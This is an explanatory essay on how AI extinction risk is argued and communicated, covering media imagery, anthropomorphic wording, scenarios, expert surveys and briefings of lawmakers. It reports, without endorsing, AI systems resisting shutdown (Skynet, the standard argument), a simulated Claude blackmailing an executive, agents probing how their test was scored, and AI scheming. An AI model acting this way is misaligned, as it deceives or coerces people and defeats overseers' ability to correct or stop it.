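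Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent a catastrophe, and the Seismic Foundation later made the same argument. Researchers in AI ethics want companies to be open about how their systems work, and safety researchers want to understand the systems' inner workings, so both are trying to make AI less opaque. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) found a significant and underrated overlap between the two fields, but it analysed what researchers write, not who funds them. The overlap has limits. Removing racist text from training data, for example, may reduce bias but do little to stop a system from seeking power.

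Even if talk of extinction drew attention away from present harms, that would be a mistake only if extinction deserved less attention than it got. In *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to *Nature*'s editorial, Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. A hypothetical 1-in-1,000 chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million deaths on average. Price cites the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed seven people after managers overruled engineers who had warned against the launch. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100.

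Price accuses *Nature*'s editors of dismissing a danger without the expertise to rule it out. Critics could reply that, by this reasoning, any imagined disaster would deserve unlimited attention if it were big enough. Price accepts that the worry is reasonable in general but answers that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. He recommends working on present and future risks together. That won't satisfy Hanna and Bender, who think the risk of extinction is imaginary and would see any money spent on it as wasted. Most of the disagreement about distraction is about how big the extinction risk is.

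### Fear as a sales pitch

The claim that extinction warnings serve AI companies became popular again after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argued that insiders who give such warnings are really saying that their own work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. Bender had told the BBC in May that these warnings are part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) adds that promises of salvation and threats of apocalypse both make advanced AI seem urgent and unavoidable, whether or not anyone can build it.

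Some critics of the warnings do not question the motives behind them. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, complained that a constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" had made things worse. But he also defended Coxon against false claims about Coxon's career, and was glad that Coxon had revealed what people inside the companies think.

*AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) offers the most plausible version of the argument that extinction warnings serve as advertising, because it doesn't require anyone to be lying. Serazio, a professor of communication, accepts that the risks may be real and says that a warning can be an advertisement "intentional or not". OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering stock market listings, and investors may place a high value on a technology that could end civilisation.

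Supporting this claim would require evidence that investors pay more after warnings of extinction. Serazio's own research suggests that companies take a different approach with customers, presumably because such warnings would not sell subscriptions. In more than seventy television commercials for AI, Serazio found themes of empowerment and efficiency, with AI organising a book club, for example.

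Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. The comparison is imperfect because the risk of takeover makes an AI sound more capable, and the risk of cancer gives cigarettes no similar appeal. But fear also hurts AI companies. According to Babwah Brennen, the Trump administration has recently restricted or delayed the release of the most advanced models on national-security grounds.

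Companies could also gain if fear of catastrophe led to rules that suited them. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) notes that California, New York and Illinois now share a template for regulating advanced models, which "may suit the largest developers" while burdening startups that build on their models. Engine has its own interest, since it lobbies for startups. But the Illinois bill requires the developers it covers to arrange yearly outside audits, which they might not have chosen.

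None of this settles whether the warnings are true, since people can profit from a warning that is accurate. Price advises decision-makers to ignore attacks on the motives of people who raise an alarm, unless the attacks bear on whether those people's advice is credible. A chief executive's financial interest does bear on credibility, so writers who want to show that the danger is real can cite better witnesses, such as Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely.

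## Do stories, images and human terms give readers a false picture?

People who fear superintelligence and people who call it a fantasy often both complain that newspapers illustrate the subject with the Terminator. Both suspect that such pictures lead readers to expect metal robots that hate them. Critics have similar doubts about saying that a program "thinks" or "wants", and about detailed scenarios that make one possible future feel like a forecast. Any of these could mislead readers even if the explanation has no factual errors. In experiments, pictures and human terms have had less effect than the critics feared, but researchers have mostly measured people's opinions of AI and seldom asked what they think it is.

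### Killer robots in the newspaper

In 2017 and 2018 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, and a Cambridge research centre held four workshops on stories about AI for more than 150 people, including AI researchers, film scholars, journalists and politicians. According to the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, stories in the English-speaking West tend to give AI a human body and to express extreme hope or fear. AI gets a human body because people treat themselves as the model of an intelligent being, fictional machines usually do human jobs, and films need actors. Journalists short of time draw on a small stock of familiar images, and many British outlets chose the Terminator for articles on AI safety.

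Fictional robots differ between countries. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), which announced the review, contrasts the Terminator with Doraemon, a pudgy robot cat in Japanese fiction who is more a friend than a threat.

One argument at the workshops was that "false fears" might draw attention away from biased software and fragile digital infrastructure, which are harder to turn into a good story, or lead governments to regulate something that needs no regulation. But some participants thought that fear of nuclear power had helped, because it pushed the people who built reactors to take safety seriously. The Royal Society suggests that researchers use famous stories as "recognisable hooks", starting with a film everyone knows and explaining what is wrong with it.

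For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 academics in the summer of 2020 and heard much the same complaints. The interviewees wanted more stories about ordinary uses of AI, such as farming and sorting the post. One wondered how people would see AI if the first film about it had been *WALL-E*, whose robot cleans up after humanity. Some also disliked that films leave out the programmers and operators, which puts all the blame on the machine.

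Almost all the interviewees said that superintelligence belonged in fiction. One called the idea that AI threatened jobs or humanity "absolute nonsense", since no system could do anything like what most people can do. That was two years before ChatGPT, and the claim now looks wrong. The interviewees also tended to treat two different beliefs as the same mistake, which weakens the complaint that stories mislead readers. A reader who thinks that AI risk requires red-eyed robots has misunderstood what the worried experts claim, but one who expects superintelligence is making a forecast that may turn out to be right.

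Neither project tested audiences. Chubb and colleagues say they studied experts' beliefs about the dominant stories, so the interviews are good evidence of what annoyed academics in 2020, but not of how films affect other people.

### Experiments with frightening images

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* tested a hopeful sentence about AI, an ominous one about the end of humanity, and several sets of pictures on the same 1,936 American adults. Each person saw either no pictures or pictures of one of three pairs: the voice assistants Alexa and Siri, two friendly household robots, or the film villains the Terminator and Ultron.

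The pictures made no detectable difference on their own, but they made a small one in combination with the text. On a scale from 0 to 4, support for AI was lowest among people who got the ominous sentence with the film villains, at 2.22, compared with an average of 2.41 for everyone who read that sentence. A newspaper that prints a picture of the Terminator above an article about extinction is using this combination, so it probably makes some readers a little more hostile to AI. No one tested whether it also makes them picture the wrong kind of machine.

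Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young, writing for the political science site Good Authority, describe a similar test with 1,000 Americans. Campaigners against autonomous weapons call them "killer robots", which their opponents call scaremongering. In the test, people who read that label were no more opposed to the weapons than people who read a drier one. Asking people which science-fiction films they had seen, just before asking about the weapons, made no general difference either.

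People who had watched a lot of these films were more opposed, especially when the film questions came first. Carpenter and Young could not randomly assign how much science fiction people had watched, so fans may differ in other ways. The result shows that a lurid name can be harmless, but "killer robot" is also a fairly accurate name for a machine that picks its own targets, and an inaccurate lurid name might do harm.

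Survey evidence supports this. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues followed a panel of Americans and found that reading technology news predicted changes in their support for AI, while watching science fiction did so only under certain conditions.

*It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments on dystopian stories in general. The stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence, but the experiments found no evidence that they reduced trust in politics or people's sense of political efficacy. Campaigners who use a similar tone may therefore have more reason to worry about encouraging radical action than about making people feel helpless.

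### What the Terminator gets right

Some writers think the *Terminator* comparison is worth keeping. Matthew Yglesias argues in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies* that misaligned AI plays a major part in the first two films. He concedes that most people remember an android that gets into fights, but the useful part is the backstory, in which the American military puts an AI called Skynet in charge of its weapons. When the operators panic and try to switch it off, Skynet starts a nuclear war to stop them.

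| In the films | In the standard argument |
|---|---|
| Skynet fights back when people try to shut it down | Almost any long-term goal gives a system a reason to resist shutdown |
| The trouble starts when Skynet becomes self-aware | The system needs no consciousness |
| Skynet builds robots that look human | The system could act through computers, factories and people |
| Human fighters have a good chance of winning | People would probably lose to a superintelligence |

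So the film covers one of the steps that newcomers find hardest but gets most of the surrounding details wrong. One academic whom Chubb and colleagues interviewed made a similar point about *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the computer HAL puts the mission above the lives of the crew. The academic called this an error of specification, which describes misalignment more exactly than many articles do.

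The value of the comparison depends on the audience. A machine-learning engineer may take it as a sign that the speaker doesn't know the subject, while it gives someone who never reads about technology a place to start. Leaving the film out doesn't stop people from thinking of it, as Engagious found when its focus groups brought it up. Mentioning the film and immediately correcting the picture it gives seems better than avoiding it or leaving that picture uncorrected. But the experiments above didn't include a correction, so they can't show whether people would remember the correction as well as the robot.

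### "Thinks" and "wants"

Human terms are hard to avoid in explanations of AI. It is shorter to say that the chess program Stockfish "wants your queen" than to explain accurately how it weighs positions. Critics say such shorthand misleads. Emily Bender objects even to "hallucination", the usual word for a chatbot's false statements, because it suggests that the program has experiences. Others fear that human terms will lead people to trust AI too much, or to blame it for decisions that companies made.

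Betty Li Hou and three colleagues tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They chose three explanatory articles on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and three on the recommendation systems that suggest films and products, then edited two versions of each set. The first version used verbs associated with people and described the AI as acting by itself. The second used plainer verbs and described the AI as a tool. For example, according to the first version, nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while according to the second, nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Similarly, recommendation systems influence what people buy in the first version, while companies use the systems to influence what people buy in the second.

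Between January and May 2026, 900 Americans with no background in computer science each read one packet of seven or eight pages. Hou and colleagues dropped anyone who missed more than two of nine questions about the text, which left 815 people. Of these, 718 had read one of the four matched packets and 97 had read a separate packet about catastrophe. Before and after reading, everyone answered questions about who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, whether safety tests work, and whether it is good for society.

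The table shows how average answers changed on three of those subjects, each on a five-point scale.

| Packet | AI is good for society | Safety testing works | Humans may lose control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human terms | +0.13 | +0.18 | −0.29 |
| Language models, plain terms | +0.13 | +0.27 | −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, human terms | +0.10 | +0.16 | −0.75 |
| Recommendation systems, plain terms | +0.05 | +0.13 | −0.69 |
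| Catastrophe | −0.40 | −0.32 | −0.14 |

The wording made almost no difference. Hou and colleagues measured the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how likely the results would be with and without an effect of wording. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the last, which asked whether AI will match human teachers. For the question about society, the results were about eight times as likely if the wording had no effect as if it had one. People who read the human terms were also no more inclined to blame the AI itself for harm.

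The catastrophe packet consisted of unedited extracts from "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks", a *New York Times* article on Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and an Anthropic report on simulations in which its model Claude threatened to expose an executive's affair. After reading it, people had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing, but their views on blame and jobs hardly changed.

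The result on loss of control was inconclusive, which is surprising because that was the packet's subject. The change in questions may explain this. To avoid repetition, the researchers used different statements before and after the reading. The earlier ones were easy to accept, such as that people may rely on AI too much, while a later one was that humans may become unable to turn advanced AI off. Agreement therefore fell in every group, but it fell least among those who had read about catastrophe. They may have become more worried about control than the other readers did, by between 0.15 and 0.6 points. However, the packets differed in subject as well as in alarm, and the main analysis did not make this comparison, so the evidence is only suggestive.

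### Why one sitting can't settle it

The finding on human terms is good evidence against a large and immediate effect, but weaker evidence against a small one. Hou and colleagues treated half a point on a five-point scale as small but meaningful, yet the whole catastrophe packet moved opinion of AI's effect on society by only 0.40 points. On the same question, the published P-values imply a margin of error of about 0.14 points either way among readers of the language-model packets. Human terms could therefore still have shifted opinion about a third as much as the eight-page catastrophe packet did.

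The participants had also heard people talk about AI in human terms for years. About 89% had used a chatbot, and chatbots routinely call themselves "I". Removing the human terms from one packet doesn't undo that. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that repeated exposure might have an effect that a single session didn't, and that even tiny shifts could matter across a whole population.

For anyone worried about distortion, a bigger gap is that no question covered whether AI has feelings or desires. Someone could finish the packet convinced that a chatbot suffers and still give the same answers about jobs and safety tests as before. The human terms were also fairly mild. Calling a recommendation system a "smart engine" is much milder than describing an AI that schemes against its makers.

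*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 2,702 people, in which texts explicitly described an AI as autonomous (able to govern itself), sentient (able to feel), both or neither. These descriptions had clear effects. Calling the AI sentient did more to make people see a mind in it and care how others treated it, while calling it autonomous did more to make AI seem threatening.

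The standard argument depends on autonomy, so most writers on AI risk would accept the second effect. But people who read that the AI was autonomous also rated it as more sentient, although the description hadn't mentioned feelings. An introduction can therefore leave readers thinking that a dangerous AI must have feelings, even if that is never stated. Stating plainly that the argument doesn't depend on feelings would be an easy precaution.

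A good definition may help too. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports a test of several definitions of AI. The two best made people more aware that AI detects patterns in data and less inclined to dwell on the idea that it is sentient or conscious. This corrects one false picture but may create another, because "detects patterns" sounds harmless and gives no idea of how an AI agent could break into a company's computers.

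Writers could also keep human verbs that describe behaviour and drop words for feelings. Saying that the agents in the July 2026 incident tried to find out how their test was scored helps readers understand what the agents did next, while calling them desperate to pass adds an emotion that nobody observed.

### When detail makes a story feel likely

Detailed scenarios can also mislead readers by seeming more probable than vaguer ones, a mistake called the conjunction fallacy. Adding a detail can never make a story more probable, because whenever the detailed version comes true, the vaguer version does too. The chances of a story's steps multiply, like those of the premises in Carlsmith's argument, so a story with five steps at 80% each has only about a 33% chance of coming true.

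Experts, too, can judge an event more likely when a story adds detail to it. In the early 1980s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off. The second group gave higher estimates, though an invasion of Poland is only one of the ways a break in relations could come about.

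The invasion gave forecasters a reason for the break, while those who heard only about the break had to think of causes themselves. Similarly, "AI might kill everyone" gives a newcomer nothing to picture, whereas *AI 2027* describes a stolen model, a leaked memo and a committee vote. A reader who doubts the bare claim may believe the story. At least one of those reactions must be wrong, but the inconsistency doesn't show which. The story may have made the reader too credulous, or it may have reminded them of a route to disaster that they should already have considered.

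Multiplying the probabilities of each step can also mislead by making a forecast look too unlikely. If each step makes the next more likely, the later figures should be higher. Five steps at 80% each give about 33%, but one at 80% followed by four at 95% gives about 65%. A critic can make almost any forecast look impossible by splitting it into enough steps and slightly lowering the probability of each.

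The *AI 2027* team never expected every detail of its plot to come true. They compared their work to the American military's war games about Taiwan, which are useful even though no war would follow the script. They argued that writing out the whole sequence made them notice questions and connections they had missed. It also committed them to predictions that others could check.

This is a good defence of writing scenarios, but only a partial defence of using them to persuade. It works against critics who reject the danger because they reject the plot. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%, and that one story accounts for 0.1 percentage points of that. If the story turns out to be impossible, the chance of catastrophe falls only to about 9.9%. But a newcomer has usually read one story and doesn't know the others, so they will judge the danger by whether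 they believe that plot.

### Writing oneself into a disaster

Some researchers have put the reader in the story. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested an AI system that asks people about their lives and then writes the opening of a story about an event that affects them. Participants continue the story for six or seven minutes while the AI suggests phrases. In one experiment, with 1,007 people, the story was about cuts to science funding that led to a 14-month wait for a specialist doctor. In another, with 894 people, it was about an attack on satellites that disrupted daily life. Both stories concerned dangers that most people have never experienced, though neither was about AI risk.

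Some participants instead read a story by an expert on the same subject, and others used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The effects below are in standard deviations.

| Effect of the personal story | Science funding | Satellite attack |
|---|---|---|
| Feels closer to one's own life, against the expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Feels closer, against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
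| Support for policy, against the expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for policy, against unrelated writing | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.67 |

The stories reliably made a danger feel closer but did much less to change what people wanted done about science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues think that many participants had already made up their minds about funding, while few had any view on satellites. In both experiments, the estimated effects were larger among people who knew little about the topic. If AI risk works the same way, a personal scenario would most affect newcomers, who are least able to judge whether it is realistic.

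The details appealed to some participants and put off others. The 14-month wait was the second most common subject of both praise and complaints. It helped some participants imagine the consequences and gave others a specific claim to reject. Among the critical comments on the satellite story, 37% called it implausible, and one participant found it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Ashkinaze and colleagues conclude that "more specificity is not always more credible". They base this on what people wrote afterwards, and didn't randomly vary the amount of detail. The complaints were also more common in the experiment where attitudes changed more, so a scenario can seem far-fetched to some readers and still persuade on average.

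Some participants became so absorbed in their own troubles that they lost sight of the policy. Others said the satellite story described the disruption but not how an attack had caused it or what would prevent one. Ashkinaze and colleagues warn that someone could use their system to make an invented danger feel personal, since the method works whether or not the danger is real.

They measured how close a danger felt and what people wanted done about it, but not how likely people thought the danger was. Researchers could test whether AI scenarios cause the conjunction fallacy by giving everyone the same story, then asking half for the chance that events unfold as described and half for the chance of any AI catastrophe by the same date. If the first group gave the higher number, the story would have misled them.

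## What do AI researchers and forecasters make of the arguments?

AI researchers disagree widely about the risk of extinction, and many barely know the arguments. Kestin and Soares took their Harvard question about extinction or severe disempowerment from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The 1,321 researchers who answered that question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so a minority must have given much higher figures. A good introduction might move the others if they had never heard the case properly, but better wording won't help much if they know the case and find it weak.

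### What machine-learning researchers liked

In 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns showed introductory material on AI safety to 28 machine-learning researchers, picked at random from authors at three leading conferences. The researchers rated how much they liked each item, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was, on scales from 1 to 7. The combined ratings gave this order:

1. "More Is Different for AI", blog posts by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt
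2. A talk by Gates on what AI researchers think about AI's future
3. Sam Bowman's essay on why language researchers should engage with AI safety
4. John Schulman's "Frequent arguments about alignment"
5. Stuart Russell's 2014 essay "Of Myths and Moonshine"
6. Paul Christiano's talk on current work in alignment
7. Ajeya Cotra's essay about the child who must hire a chief executive
8. Joe Carlsmith's talk on power-seeking AI

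The bottom three were favourites among people already worried about AI, and Gates and Burns admired them too. The researchers said they wanted to hear from other AI researchers and to see empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on existential risk. The sample was only 28 people, so small differences in rank mean little, and Gates and Burns treat several as ties.

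The ratings also don't show which material best explained AI risk. One reader pointed out that Steinhardt's posts hardly discuss the subject, so an article that never mentioned AI risk could have won. Another guessed that most researchers would read Steinhardt and carry on as before, while those who watched Gates's talk would at least learn why some people expect a catastrophe. Gates replied that there was no data on this.

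One person defended starting with uncontroversial material, because researchers might then work out the alarming implications for themselves. A reader objected, fearing that people would start choosing arguments because they were convincing rather than because they were true. Both have a point, but it is hard to call a text an introduction to AI risk if it leaves out the danger.

### Tone, vocabulary or reputation?

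The eight items differed in subject, author, length and vocabulary, so the ranking can't show which of these mattered. A commenter on *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, the write-up of the study, suspected that people call a claim insightful when someone they respect makes it and speculative when a stranger does. The commenter suggested testing this by swapping the authors' names. Gates agreed that status was probably important but doubted there would be enough time, money or access to researchers to run the test.

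Authors' reputations can't fully explain the rankings. Russell wrote the standard AI textbook, yet his essay ranked below the talk by Gates, who is not an AI researcher. But the talk reported AI researchers' views and addressed their objections, so it may have benefited from their reputations.

A better test would use two versions of one argument, such as Carlsmith's, one in philosophical terms and one in the vocabulary of machine learning. Half the copies of each version would carry a philosopher's name and half a well-known AI researcher's, with the permission of both. If ratings typically vary by 1.5 points around their average, about 300 readers would be enough to detect a half-point effect of either the vocabulary or the name. If one researcher in ten replied, recruiting that many would take 3,000 emails.

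### Knowing the idea without the term

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports a survey by Severin Field, who emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers. Of these, 111 took part. Each participant was randomly assigned one of four readings: Russell's essay, Bill Joy's warning from 2000, a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *Wired* article that mentioned neither extinction nor human-level AI. Respondents found Russell's arguments the most plausible and convincing.

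Russell's essay ranked only fifth in the earlier study, but the readings there included work by several other machine-learning researchers. The other readings in Field's survey were a journalist's piece, a dramatic forecast and Joy's essay, which is only partly about AI. One respondent complained that a reading offered "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

None of the readings clearly changed what people believed. Field suggests that experts hold settled worldviews and may be defensive about them, but the small sample is a simpler explanation. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text. If individual changes vary by about one point on the five-point scale, the margin of error for each text is about 0.4 points. Eight pages about catastrophe moved the public's opinion of AI by about that much in the experiment on human terms, so Field's result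 is weak evidence that experts are harder to persuade than other people.

The survey is more informative about what experts knew. Respondents rated their familiarity with several concepts, including some from ordinary machine learning.

| Concept | Field | Never heard of it, or only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | AI safety | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI that is more capable than people) | AI safety | 58% |
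| Instrumental convergence | AI safety | 63% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | Machine learning | 43% |
| Markov random fields | Machine learning | 41% |

The survey's abstract wrongly states that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. In fact, 21% knew it well or fairly well.

Field thinks scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. Among people who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. But people who are already worried have more reason to learn technical terms like this. Field also recruited most of the safety researchers in the sample through a safety fellowship, so they would be both familiar with the terms and concerned. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim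 that catastrophic risks are overstated was only 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. At Harvard, Kestin and Soares found no significant link between how much people had heard about the arguments and how high they rated the risk before the event.

Researchers may also know an idea without knowing the term for it. About half of Field's respondents agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence means. Two in five had little or no familiarity with some standard machine learning concepts, so it is unsurprising that more were unfamiliar with the vocabulary of a neighbouring field. A writer addressing researchers can explain why a system might resist being switched off without first teaching them the term.

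### Objections in conversation

Early in 2022, before ChatGPT, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about parts of the standard argument for AI risk. *Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* (Shermohammed and Gates, 2023) found them fairly evenly split on whether highly intelligent systems would dangerously fail to do what their designers intended, and on whether such systems would resist being shut off.

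The researchers' objections differed from the public's. The most common reason Americans gave for rejecting the 2023 statement on extinction was that other problems mattered more, but only 11 of the 97 researchers called AI less dangerous than other large risks. Researchers more often disputed how the danger would arise, saying that developers wouldn't give a system an objective that caused dangerous behaviour, or that testing and oversight would catch it. An introduction written for the public may therefore focus on objections that few researchers have.

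Gates also contacted the researchers again five to six months later, which none of the public experiments on AI risk did. At that point, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. A long conversation can answer a particular person's objections, so it could plausibly have more effect than an essay. But the results are self-reported, and some researchers may have wanted to please the interviewer.

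### Eight weeks of argument

In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. Eleven were worried experts and eleven were sceptics, including nine superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting events. For eight weeks they read background material and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31.

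The median sceptic's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The worried group's estimate was still more than 160 times as high as the sceptics'. The institute counted only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, which is narrower than existential risk as defined here.

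Even the small changes weren't all due to the discussion. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4. Participants had 80 hours of explanation, more than any introduction could give a newcomer, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so missing explanations can't be the main reason they disagreed.

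The sceptics and the worried group differed more in their starting assumptions. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, while the worried group thought of the many large animals that died out when humans arrived. The sceptics also doubted that arguments with several steps were much use for predicting the future. A clearer statement of Carlsmith's six premises will not persuade someone who distrusts such arguments.

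The two groups looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and might narrow their disagreement. One of the best was whether evaluators would conclude that an AI could survive on its own and avoid being switched off. They expected the answer to close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap between a typical pair of participants. They were much closer on whether AI would have severe effects over the next thousand years, including extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. Much of their disagreement was about how soon a disaster might come and how bad it would be.

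The institute had chosen people because they strongly disagreed, so they were probably harder to persuade than a researcher with no firm opinion. Small changes are also common in adversarial collaborations like this one. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34% of scholars who had worked with an intellectual opponent said their beliefs had changed, 24% said they had not and 41% said it was complicated. At Harvard, by contrast, newcomers raised their estimates substantially in about an hour, so explanations may matter most before someone has formed a view.

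### What events changed

In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. AI reached that level in July 2025. Superforecasters also underestimated progress on three other benchmarks by more than the experts did. This is a reason to trust them less about the speed of AI progress, but it doesn't show that they are wrong about extinction. Across all the tournament questions with known answers, including those on climate and weapons, forecasters' accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on existential risk.

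Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) followed a larger panel for nine months. Panellists predicted AI's importance by 2040 on a scale where electricity counts as 8 and agriculture as 9. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, so the gap between them roughly halved, although no one had arranged a debate. Events may have influenced the forecasts more than argument did. The scale measures importance rather than danger, and about 70% of the superforecasters expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive.

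### Briefing legislators

Legislators start out closer to the public than to researchers. García Martínez (2025), who briefs British parliamentarians for the campaign group ControlAI, reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that 80% to 85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for basic tasks. One staffer said ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes.

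ControlAI asks legislators to support a public statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. The statement begins by noting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Several staffers and MPs predicted that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", but García Martínez (2026), in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, reports that more than 100 parliamentarians have now done so. This shows that the word doesn't necessarily deter politicians, but not that they expect extinction, since the statement only reports what others have said about it. The signatories do endorse the claim that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security.

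García Martínez opens with the experts' warning and shows legislators the list of names, because a campaigner who just says that AI might kill everyone has little authority. Expert opinion was the least persuasive argument in AI Impacts' poll of the public, but politicians may need it more, because they have to justify an unusual position to colleagues and voters. Some legislators suspect the company heads of hyping their products, a suspicion that conservatives in the Engagious focus groups may have shared. García Martínez responds by pointing to Hinton and Bengio, and to employees who were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak out.

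In the briefings, García Martínez avoids jargon and explains that an AI need not be conscious or evil to scheme. Parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that no engineer programs an AI to deceive people. One interrupted to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" García Martínez now brings up practical steps earlier, which fits the research on efficacy. Legislators also have more options than most readers. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill against superintelligence that ControlAI had drafted, though bills of this type very rarely become law, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

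About a third of the legislators in the first 70 or so briefings supported the statement. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* by lgonza (2026), who belongs to a group that works with ControlAI, reports that the share who signed after a meeting was about 48.5% by May 2026. If the two figures are comparable, well over half of the later meetings must have succeeded. The explanation may have improved with practice, but García Martínez also found that support spread more easily once 40 to 50 colleagues had signed. Deepfakes had also made AI a more pressing political issue.

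The legislators had also agreed to a meeting, and no comparison group heard a different briefing. ControlAI could learn more by randomly opening each briefing with either the experts' warning or a recent incident, then asking each legislator a week later to explain the danger in their own words.
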